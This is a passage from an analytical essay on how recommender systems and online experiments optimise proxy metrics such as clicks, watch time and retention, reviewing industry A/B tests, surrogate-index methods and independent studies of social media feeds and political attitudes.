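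*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a fault gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were worse. Bing's executives had made query share and revenue per search their long-term goals. A team that sought only to maximise those figures in its tests would have chosen to make the search engine worse.

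The engineers split the volume of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so no change can improve the first factor. Queries per session should usually fall as search results improve, because people find their answers sooner, but the number also falls when they give up. That left sessions per user, which Bing made a key part of its criterion for judging tests, on the assumption that satisfied people come back. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other metrics. The engineers repaired the metric by thinking about what it meant. Christiano expects people to manage this only while systems remain simple enough. This case was also easy because anyone could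 see that the search results were bad.

Google's search advertising group studied a slower effect, in which people learn to ignore advertisements after repeatedly seeing poor ones and to click more after seeing good ones. This learning is hard to measure because it is small compared with the immediate effect of showing more advertisements, which also varies with the season and with other updates. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe a simple method in which two groups see different advertisements for about three months and then both see the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the groups learned earlier.

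The drawback is that there are no results until the end. Google therefore added a third group, made up of different people each day, who see the new version for that day only. Each day, this group and the long-term group see the same advertisements, but only the long-term group has had weeks to get used to them. In ten tests of changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, people's readiness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

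Some invented figures show how such a curve can mislead a short test. Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 5 per cent at once, while the readiness to click falls after t days by

8% × (1 − e^(−t/60))

On day 14 the fall is 1.7 per cent and revenue is still up 3.3 per cent, so a two-week test would have supported the launch. The gain disappears around day 54, and revenue eventually settles 3.4 per cent below its starting level.

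Google used its measurements to predict long-term effects from short-term metrics. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and over two years it cut the number of ads on mobile search by about half. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) conclude in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked on drives users' learning. This is good evidence that a company can find and repair a slow harm. But Google had an advantage because the harm showed up in its own logs as fewer ad clicks, which cost it money. Even so, each three-month study supplied one data point, and the effects of changing the page's design were much harder to predict than those of changing ad quality.

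Managers may also have reasons not to look for long-term effects. *Optimizing for the wrong thing* (2023), a blog post about data-driven companies, imagines an executive whose bonus depends on next quarter's advertising revenue. The executive adds advertisements, collects the bonus and changes jobs before users drift away. Even an executive who stays is fairly safe from blame, because it is hard to prove that the advertisements caused the loss of users.

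### Notifications, tabloid videos and quality rules

Facebook's analysts tested sending people only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. Visits fell at first, but the analysts suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the service more, so they continued the test for a year. Visits gradually recovered, and by the end the people who got fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the others, according to the analysts' own account, quoted in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023). A company that based launches strictly on two-week results would have rejected the change.

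Instagram has since made a similar change. In *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025), Meta reports that it now sends fewer and more varied notifications and gets higher engagement rates. This is weaker evidence, because an engagement rate rises whenever a company stops sending notifications that people ignore, even if nobody uses the app more.

YouTube has changed its metrics several times, each time addressing a real fault but introducing another proxy. After it added watch time to clicks in 2012, it found that watch time also had faults, and it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. YouTube also surveys viewers about particular videos. Because only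 some of them respond, it trained a model to predict everyone else's answers, and it uses such predictions in ranking. These predictions can be rough; one platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means that the predictions accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation.

The slowest reversal was at Facebook, which gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality rules. Removing the rules against clickbait and "ad farms" had the largest effect. After a month these users were more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. The one-month results alone would have given Facebook a reason to drop the rules for everybody.

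### How often short and long tests disagree

Despite these cases, most people who run short tests do not think the tests usually mislead. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom considered it rare for an effect to change sign between the short and the long run. At Netflix, a comparison of 200 A/B tests found that the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95 per cent of cases. Kohavi and colleagues found no test at Microsoft in which a statistically significant result had become significant in the opposite direction as users got used to a change.

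Even at a rate of 5 per cent, a company that runs 10,000 tests a year would decide 500 of them differently if it waited two months, although many of those would presumably have tiny effects close to the threshold. Two months would not have been long enough to detect the reversals that Facebook saw only after a year or two.

The experts at the workshop expected reversals mainly in three areas: rules about the quality or relevance of content, games that take too much money from players, and prices. A feed's short-term metrics are most likely to conflict with its users' interests in the first area, so reversals may be fairly common among tests relevant to drift even if they are rare among tests in general.

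Published cases prove that reversals happen, but nobody outside the companies can work out how often, because companies choose what to publish. The experts thought that the public literature exaggerates how common reversals are because they make interesting stories. The literature may also underreport them, since a company has much more reason to describe a harm that it found and fixed than one that it left in place. The Facebook test of weaker quality rules became public through internal documents and a journalist's book. Companies also stop most tests with very bad early results, so the tests that run for months are not a representative sample. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

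### Slow effects in a two-week test

Tests last from about three days to three months, and a survey of 13 organisations found that most last two weeks or less. One reason this can be too short is that people try a new button because it is new, and the effect shrinks when they lose interest. When Pinterest tested badges for more than a year, the gain in daily users fell from 7 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

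Analysts can't reliably read trends from the first few days of an experiment. Kohavi and colleagues show a chart in which an effect climbs steadily for four days and seems about to turn positive. Both groups had the same version of the product, so the true effect was zero. Early results vary widely because they come from few users, and as more users are included, the average moves towards the true effect, which looks like a trend.

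Users also learn, as they did with Google's advertisements, and what they learn from a change can outlast it. Another fault at Bing gave some users a very bad experience, and three months later their behaviour had still not fully returned to its earlier level. This is direct evidence for the earlier worry that rolling back a change may not undo its effects on users.

Departures take time as well. On social media, according to the workshop, a change in ranking takes about a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test captures

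1 − 2^(−14/30) ≈ 28%

of it. A loss that will reach 1 per cent appears as 0.28 per cent, which is easy to mistake for noise. Some slow effects take longer still. In an experiment with advertisements on the radio service Pandora, effects after one year could be more than double those after two months. Short tests also over-represent very active users, and they leave out anyone who doesn't open the app while the test is running.

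Running a test for longer does not always make it more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for sessions per user, the metric Bing trusted most, hardly narrowed over a month, because differences between users grew as fast as the data did. A longer test lets a slow effect develop, but detecting it may also require more users.

Creators' responses are the hardest to study because creators, like the page owners in Macedonia, adapt to the feed that most people see. A ranking formula tested on 1 per cent of users gives them no reason to change what they make until it launches. Hohnhold and colleagues note the same limitation in advertising tests, where randomising users cannot reveal how advertisers and publishers will react. A holdout does not solve this problem, because its members choose from the same altered catalogue as everyone else.

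### Losses that accumulate over many launches

Even if no effect ever changed sign, small losses could build up unnoticed. Suppose a company makes 500 launches, each of which adds 0.05 per cent to watch time and takes 0.02 per cent from something the company does not measure, such as how glad people are afterwards of the time they spent. These invented changes compound:

watch time: 1.0005^500 = 1.28

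gladness: 0.9998^500 = 0.90

Watch time ends up 28 per cent higher, and people are about 10 per cent less glad. The company never learns of any of the small losses here, unlike in the earlier example of guardrails, where it had approved each one.

The company would have trouble measuring the loss in any one test. The logs record everyone's watch time. With 100 million users in each group and a standard deviation equal to the average, the standard error of the difference is 0.014 per cent, so a gain of 0.05 per cent is easy to detect. But the company has to ask people to find out whether they are glad. If it surveys a million people in each group and the standard deviation of their answers is half the average, the standard error is 0.07 per cent, more than three times the loss it is trying to detect.

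The company cannot detect the loss from each launch, but it could detect the total loss by comparing users with a holdout that had received none of the 500 launches. With only 1,000 survey answers from each group, the standard error would be 2.2 per cent, less than a quarter of the total loss.

The example assumes that every launch pushes in the same direction. If each launch were equally likely to add or subtract 0.02 per cent, 500 of them would typically change the total by less than half a per cent. The danger therefore depends on whether selecting for watch time tends to favour changes that people regret. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content gives a reason why it might, and a long holdout with a survey would test whether it does.

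Holdouts cost money, since engineers must keep old versions working and some users go without improvements. At least seven platforms nevertheless run some tests of single features for three months or more. Sigerson and colleagues point out that many long tests compare the old version with one that keeps changing. The result then reflects a series of updates, so it is hard to tell what each one contributed or what the latest version alone would do.

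### Surrogates and the surrogate paradox

Companies that cannot wait for a long test can try to predict its result. A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. The best-known method, the surrogate index of the economist Susan Athey and her co-authors, combines several early measurements. From past records, analysts calculate

h(S, X) = the average later outcome among users with early metrics S and characteristics X

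The outcome might be whether someone still uses the service after six months, and S might include the first week's visits and watch time. The analysts then run a short test and compare the average value of h in the two groups:

predicted long-term effect = average h with the change − average h without it

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this method. The first is that the short test compares like with like, which randomisation ensures. The second, comparability, is that early metrics and later outcomes are related in the same way in the old records as in the new test. The third, surrogacy, is the most demanding. Once a user's early metrics and characteristics are known, the version the user received must not help predict the later outcome.

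*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains two ways surrogacy can fail. First, the change may affect the outcome by a route that the early metrics do not capture, such as a loss of trust. Adding more early metrics can help with that. Second, an unobserved trait may influence both the early metrics and the outcome, in which case the index can fail even if the early metrics capture everything the change does.

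Suppose half of a site's users have free time and half are busy, and the site cannot tell them apart. Those with free time watch 60 minutes a day, and 90 per cent of them are still there after six months. The busy ones watch 20 minutes a day, and 50 per cent of them stay. In these records, each extra minute goes with one extra percentage point of retention. The site now tests autoplay, which makes everyone watch 10 minutes more. A straight line fitted to the records predicts that retention will rise from 70 to 80 per cent. But people regret the extra minutes, and 2 in every 100 leave because of them, so retention falls to 68 per cent.

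This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves a measurement that predicted the outcome well but makes the outcome worse. Randomisation does not prevent this, because the A/B test correctly shows only that autoplay adds 10 minutes. The link between minutes and retention comes from records in which free time caused both.

A company can also create the paradox by targeting the surrogate directly. One expert at the workshop described a team that notices that people active seven days after a test begins tend to be active at 60 days too. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it raises seven-day activity in a way that has little to do with why that activity used to predict activity at 60 days. A more basic problem is that a permanent launch, such as a new ranking formula, keeps affecting people after the first week, so the first week's metrics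 cannot capture its whole effect.

Surrogates can still be useful. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of how to choose customers to target, a surrogate index's predictions after the first month were indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing customers by their revenue in the first few months did not detectably improve on existing practice. Two organisations at the workshop said that launch decisions based on their indices mostly agreed with those based on long-term outcomes. However, researchers who checked a range of methods against Pandora's 21-month experiment found that estimates from ordinary records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

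The experts preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, by checking whether changes that raised an early metric also raised the later one. But a test group that happens to contain keener users will score higher on both metrics, even if the change did nothing. Analysts who randomly assign users to simulated tests with no change therefore still find strong correlations between the effects on different metrics. They can avoid this problem by splitting the users in each real test into two halves, then measuring the early effect in one half and the later effect in the other. They also need at least as many long tests as there are metrics in the index, and few companies have enough.

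Many of the experts favoured the simplest surrogate, the short-term value of the same metric they care about in the long term. It is often hard to improve on, and staff can explain it. The experts distrusted complicated indices because the people who approve launches want to know why a number moved. These companies will apparently give up some predictive power for a metric they can explain, which is slight evidence against the premise that understanding gives way to trial and error.

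### Predicting return visits and long-term value

Recent systems build predictions of long-term value into the ranking. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest looked for early signs that an occasional user would become a regular one. Researchers started with people who had been active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks. About 4 per cent of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the researchers looked at what this group had done differently. Given one person who made this change and one who didn't, a model predicting the change ranked the right person higher 65 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

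People who clicked a lot, or looked briefly at many kinds of content, were more likely to become regular users. But when the engineers counted actions per item seen and compared that rate with each person's own recent habit, the relation turned negative. Saving items and following chains of related ones were good signs by both methods. A metric can therefore look like a sign of lasting interest merely because people who see more also click more.

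Pinterest now rewards deeper activity in its ranking and penalises items that people open and abandon within a second. A/B tests showed gains in engagement and retention, and the company uses the method in its home feed, search, related items and notifications. Its engineers reason that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, and that people who have longer sessions return sooner, but they acknowledge that the evidence for this is observational. The same pattern also fits people who are forming a habit they would rather not have, and the reward does not distinguish them from people who return because they value the service.

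A metric may predict spending well without being a good way to increase it, as the surrogate paradox illustrates. In *DCEO*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), engineers at the Chinese shopping site Taobao, start from this distinction. They train one network to estimate a user's later purchases from a proxy, and another to construct the proxy so that raising it by a fixed percentage raises the estimate as much as possible. In a 41-day A/B test, the learned proxy increased the value of goods sold by 0.36 per cent compared with the usual proxy. The first network learns from ordinary logs, however, so an unseen trait can bias its estimates, as free time did for the site with autoplay. The randomised test is therefore better evidence, but it covers six weeks of sales and cannot show whether buyers were pleased with what they bought.

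### A sleep reminder that increased night-time use

While these projects aimed to raise use, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce it between one and five in the morning. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) describe the experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. For a week in the spring of 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. During those hours, it added a small constant to the videos' ranking scores for randomly chosen users, and stopped for each user once they had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 per cent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the second.

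Night-time use was 14.75 per cent higher in the first group than in the second, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks after the campaign. Night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week. These effects came from changing at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user receives in a day.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it. The reminders produced the missing data, and the system then adjusted those users' feeds. In support, they found that for weeks afterwards the feeds contained larger shares of games, anime and sport. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain most. Celebrity recommendations also seemed to grow most among people who had previously received a moderate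 amount, as the theory predicts, but these differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The randomised comparison is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but the explanation is less certain. The videos may have worked as advertisements for celebrities or for the platform. Luo and colleagues cannot fully exclude this, though they note that people did not watch more live broadcasts. Extra viewing at night could also have changed the mix of videos by itself, if people prefer games and anime at that hour. The figures imply that night-time use rose by 93 per cent among people who received a reminder because of the campaign, a remarkable result for a single video of under half a minute. Another platform would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the size of the effect.

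The campaign's designers clearly misunderstood its effect, since they expected use to fall and it rose. This is weak evidence of lost control, because the platform tried one gentle measure, did not try a firm one such as closing the feed at night, and earns money from every extra hour. The rise was also visible within the first week to anyone checking for a fall. A manager who judged launches by total use would have recorded the campaign as a success.

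### Retention as a proxy

In nearly all of these experiments, the long-term metric used to correct the short-term one was itself a count of visits, use or money. By that standard, ranking by predicted engagement does well even in the long term. Several platforms have kept random groups of users on roughly chronological feeds, and for months or years those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to return. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent was down 3 per cent after ten days and still falling when the test ended. These results are evidence against the idea that engagement ranking soon drives users away, although the ranked feeds also contained quality rules, which may partly explain the results.

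Higher retention can still reflect habit, as in the earlier example of the habit-forming feed. Facebook's notification test is more convincing than most because the company reported that satisfaction and use both rose. Such agreement is hard to establish elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes in ranking can alter how often people report particular experiences, such as harassment, but seldom shift overall satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical test to detect. A test that finds no effect on well-being may therefore mean that the change did no harm, or that the harm was too small to detect, as it would have been in every test at the company with 500 launches.

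## Independent experiments on live social media feeds

Outside researchers can ask people what they think of the posts in their feeds. Companies did not use these answers to choose their algorithms, so researchers can use them as a separate check for drift. Most outside studies compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows.

### Posts that provoke people and posts that people want

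In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report an audit of Twitter (now X) conducted in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each user, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then read all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one.

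Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than 68 per cent of chronological tweets. Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75. The algorithm's political tweets were also more hostile to the reader's opponents (0.24), and readers felt worse about those opponents after reading them (0.17). The algorithm's tweets left readers slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, since platforms favour algorithms that bring people back.

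The researchers also asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it on Twitter. People wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A company that measured only time spent would have seen an improvement and missed that people wanted the political tweets less, much as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive users.

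The overall result is evidence against the idea that engagement ranking gives people a worse feed than no ranking at all. Still, the benefit was small for an algorithm that predicted ten kinds of engagement, since a chronological feed doesn't use any predictions of what people like. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence, because people often follow accounts it has shown them, whose posts then fill their chronological feeds. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats.

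A later audit suggests how the gap could arise. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users tended to follow accounts that expressed their own values (average correlation 0.30). But among those accounts' posts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that expressed other values (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was clear for Democrats (−0.23) and slight for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

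Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not, and Democrats' replies went slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 7 per cent of the recorded reactions, but in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. People who reply to argue may therefore teach the algorithm to show them more posts they disagree with. Epstein and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their data on individual reactions come from only 149 people. X could test the hypothesis by lowering the weight on replies for some users and asking them afterwards about their feeds.

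### Large changes in feeds without changes in attitudes

If ranked feeds make people angrier at their political opponents, a few months without ranking might reduce the hostility. Academics and Meta staff tested this during the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram chronological feeds from late September to late December, as reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*.

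*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people with chronological feeds used both platforms much less and spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, the share of uncivil content in the feed fell by almost half, while the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent of the feed, and posts from the other side from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. Guess and colleagues had predicted a fall in polarisation, but found no significant change in hostility between parties, views on issues, political knowledge or turnout.

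Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed all reshared posts, which reduced the political news and material from untrustworthy sources that users saw but had no detectable effect on polarisation. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for its treatment group. It involved 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

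These experiments were not fully independent. Michael Wagner, the professor whom the project appointed to observe the collaboration, judged the studies rigorous but said that Meta had influenced the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence. Researchers also dispute what the chronological feed was compared with. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranked feed during the experiment, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent around that time.

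Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological share is set at 100, the ranked share was about 59. Had the emergency changes reduced the ranked share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 / 0.76), and the ranked feed's advantage would have been 22 per cent instead of 41. This rough estimate probably corrects too much, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

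The criticism applies more directly to the findings about what people saw than to the finding about their attitudes, though Bagchi and colleagues argue that it could affect other results too. It points to a general problem for outside researchers, who must publish their plans in advance while the platform can change the feed they are studying without telling anyone. If the emergency changes did cause the fall, they are also evidence that Facebook could control what its feed showed, since it reduced a specific kind of content within weeks.

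The best experiments on whether YouTube draws viewers towards extreme politics, as it is reputed to do, also found little effect. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and offered real YouTube videos on gun control or the minimum wage. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, people watched a first video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four agreed with the video they had just watched, while for others the four were evenly split. The fourth experiment gave people fixed sequences of videos, some of which grew steadily more extreme.

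The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose 12 points fewer. Participants' opinions hardly changed. The exceptions, both in the same minimum-wage experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates on a scale from 0 to 1. Moderates' opinions did respond to whether their first video was liberal or conservative, which shows that the method could detect persuasion.

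These results are good evidence against the claim that half an hour of one-sided recommendations radicalises ordinary viewers. They are weaker evidence about YouTube itself, because the slanted version replaced only one recommendation in four and the slant did not come from an engagement metric. Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects on small groups of vulnerable people or on people who watch for years. They also found that real YouTube recommendations after extreme videos were slightly more moderate, although they collected their data after YouTube made changes in 2019.

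### Experiments that changed attitudes

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of post, whereas a chronological feed alters many things at once. Their study, published in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension that intercepted people's feeds on X and sent them to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties, and marked any post with at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

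In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the experiment. After three days with their usual feeds, one group spent a week with the marked posts pushed far down, which cut their exposure by 91 per cent. Another group saw 23 per cent more of these posts than its own comparison group. The day after the experiment, Piccardi and colleagues asked how warmly people felt towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs.

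Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect, about two degrees out of a hundred, with about three years of change in American partisan hostility, which makes it sound larger. The uncertainty range for the first result is also wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Still, the two effects are similar in size and opposite in direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Most participants also said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have guessed what answers the researchers wanted.

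The experiment found no significant loss of visits, time spent, likes or reposts, but it was too small to show that a platform could hide hostile posts without reducing engagement. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46 per cent of posts, compared with 0.74 per cent in their comparison group, and even this drop of more than a third was not statistically significant. A company concerned about losing 0.05 per cent of time spent would need far more data. The result is more encouraging as evidence about control, because a few outsiders removed most hostile posts from people's feeds without any help from X.

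*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large experiment, which tested X's own algorithm. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in summer 2023. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

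| Percentage of users who | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Viewed Ukraine's president unfavourably | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure, while switching it off had no significant effect. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

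Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This supports the earlier worry that a company may restore old software without restoring its users' old habits.

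The evidence for persistence is indirect, however. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the comparison is between two groups of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. The difference in outcomes remained after adjusting for such traits, but the groups may differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as their desire for control. The chronological group was fairly small, at about 1,200 people.

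It is also unclear how much of the political effect comes from engagement metrics. X's owner may have had political aims, though an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners. The experiment measured a real shift in preferences, which was only an assumption in the simulations. But it does not support Russell's further claim that systems gain by making people more predictable, because Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether the new opinions led to more clicks.

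### Why a feed can change feelings but not attitudes

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things at different times. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about their opponents immediately after reading a tweet. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale while using a feed with fewer hostile posts. A survey the next day about their emotions over the previous week found no significant difference. A feed can therefore repeatedly make someone angry while they use it without changing how they answer a general question a few weeks later.

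One feed is also only a small part of what shapes a general attitude, such as someone's opinion of Republicans, which may draw on years of conversations, elections and television news. Political news with links made up only about 4 per cent of what American adults saw on Facebook during the election period, so even a large change in that share is a small change in everything a person hears about politics. In addition, few voters change their minds late in a bitter campaign.

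The effects of different changes within a feed may also cancel out. Facebook's chronological feed contained less incivility but more material from untrustworthy sources, which could have pushed attitudes in opposite directions. This would help explain why removing one kind of hostile post had an effect but replacing the whole ranking did not. However, the studies covered different platforms, years and groups of people, so this explanation is a conjecture.

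Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm affected people's views of current events, but found no effect on party loyalty. Many people have supported the same party for decades, so their loyalty is harder to change than their opinion of a criminal investigation that began last month. Researchers who measured only polarisation would have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect.

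None of the null results directly shows whether people get the feed they want, because someone may regret an hour of political quarrels and still keep the same opinions. The audit in which people rated individual tweets is better evidence than any of the polarisation experiments for the premise that proxies diverge from goals.

### Ranking by something other than engagement

Milli and colleagues used participants' ratings to simulate a different feed. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a person had rated as 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's, and people reported feeling happier when they read its tweets.

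Much of the improvement came from showing people fewer tweets from their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. The proportion of attacks on their opponents was about the same. Compared with Twitter's feed, the new feed did not significantly change how people felt about either side. People may enjoy hostility when it is aimed at somebody else. If so, a feed that follows their stated wishes could satisfy them and still be bad for politics.

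When tweets had equal scores, the researchers chose the ones without hostility to opponents instead of choosing at random. In the simulation, this greatly reduced hostile content without leaving people with more tweets from their own side. But the choice was among only twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected. Nobody used the resulting feed, so the simulation cannot show whether people would have spent less time on it or come back less often. A working version would also have to predict most of the ratings, as YouTube does with its surveys.

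Another proposal is to favour posts that people on both sides approve of. Suppose 90 per cent of Democrats and 20 per cent of Republicans approve of post A, while the figures for post B are 55 and 50 per cent. With equal numbers in each party, A has the higher average, at 55 per cent against 52.5. If a platform ranks posts by the lower of the two figures, B ranks higher, at 50 per cent against 20. This would make it harder for posts to succeed by pleasing one side at the other's expense. It could also push an accurate report down the feed because it embarrasses one party, and the platform would have to guess users' politics. None of the experiments described here ranked a feed this way, so they don't measure its effects on attitudes or use.

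Piccardi and colleagues' method needs neither surveys nor guesses about who approves, but someone must decide which attitudes count as harmful and trust a language model to recognise them. If a company rewarded its staff for lowering the model's count of hostile posts, that count would become another proxy, and people could avoid being counted by rewording their hostile posts.

### Slow effects and the rest of the network

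The longest of these experiments lasted three months, whereas the worry about drift concerns years. A simple calculation shows how much could happen in between. Suppose a feed cools people's feelings towards the other party by d degrees a day, while a fraction r of the accumulated effect fades daily. After t days the total effect is

(d / r) × (1 − (1 − r)^t)

If d is 0.01 degrees and r is 0.2 per cent, the effect is 0.8 degrees after 90 days and 4.4 degrees after three years. Piccardi and colleagues designed their experiment to detect effects of about 2 degrees, so it would probably have missed this effect even if it had run for three months. But if d were 0.05 degrees, the effect would be 4.1 degrees after 90 days, and a large experiment should have found it. The null results therefore make fast effects less likely but don't rule out slow ones.

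Another problem is that the 2020 studies started late. Most participants had used Facebook for years, and their friends, groups and habits had formed under earlier versions of the algorithm. Removing the ranking for three months can test whether its effects wear off quickly, but it can't show what the same people would have been like if the ranking had never existed.

Other people's feeds also stayed as they were. Someone given a chronological feed in 2020 still read posts by friends who were reacting to ranked feeds, and, as in companies' own tests, people had no reason to change what they wrote. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of the posts people write are hostile, and ranking raises the hostile share of what they see to 20 per cent. Giving one person a chronological feed lowers that person's share to 10 per cent. If everybody got one, people might lose interest in hostility,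 and only 6 per cent of the posts they write might be hostile. The experiment would then have found a drop of 10 percentage points, when changing everyone's feed would have produced a drop of 14. An experiment could also overstate the effect, since chronological feeds reward accounts that post constantly, and those accounts might turn out to be worse.

Researchers could capture more of this by changing the feeds of whole communities whose members mostly read one another, then comparing them with similar communities left alone. That would need a platform's cooperation and many separate communities. Outsiders could more easily track drift by repeating the same audit every year. The 2023 and 2024 audits of Twitter and X addressed different questions, so they cannot show whether the gap between what people react to and what they want is growing.

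## Company records, court evidence and regulators' findings

Internal memos, sworn testimony and regulators' files can be strong evidence of how a problem arose, who knew about it and what managers chose to do, and they sometimes show why. An experiment can show that a metric no longer tracks a goal, but it seldom shows what the people in charge knew or why they acted as they did. The documents and testimony are much weaker evidence of how large the harm was or how often companies behave this way, because whistleblowers, lawyers and investigators look for material that points to a fault, and people rarely leak memos about successful launches.

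### The aim behind Facebook's 2018 formula

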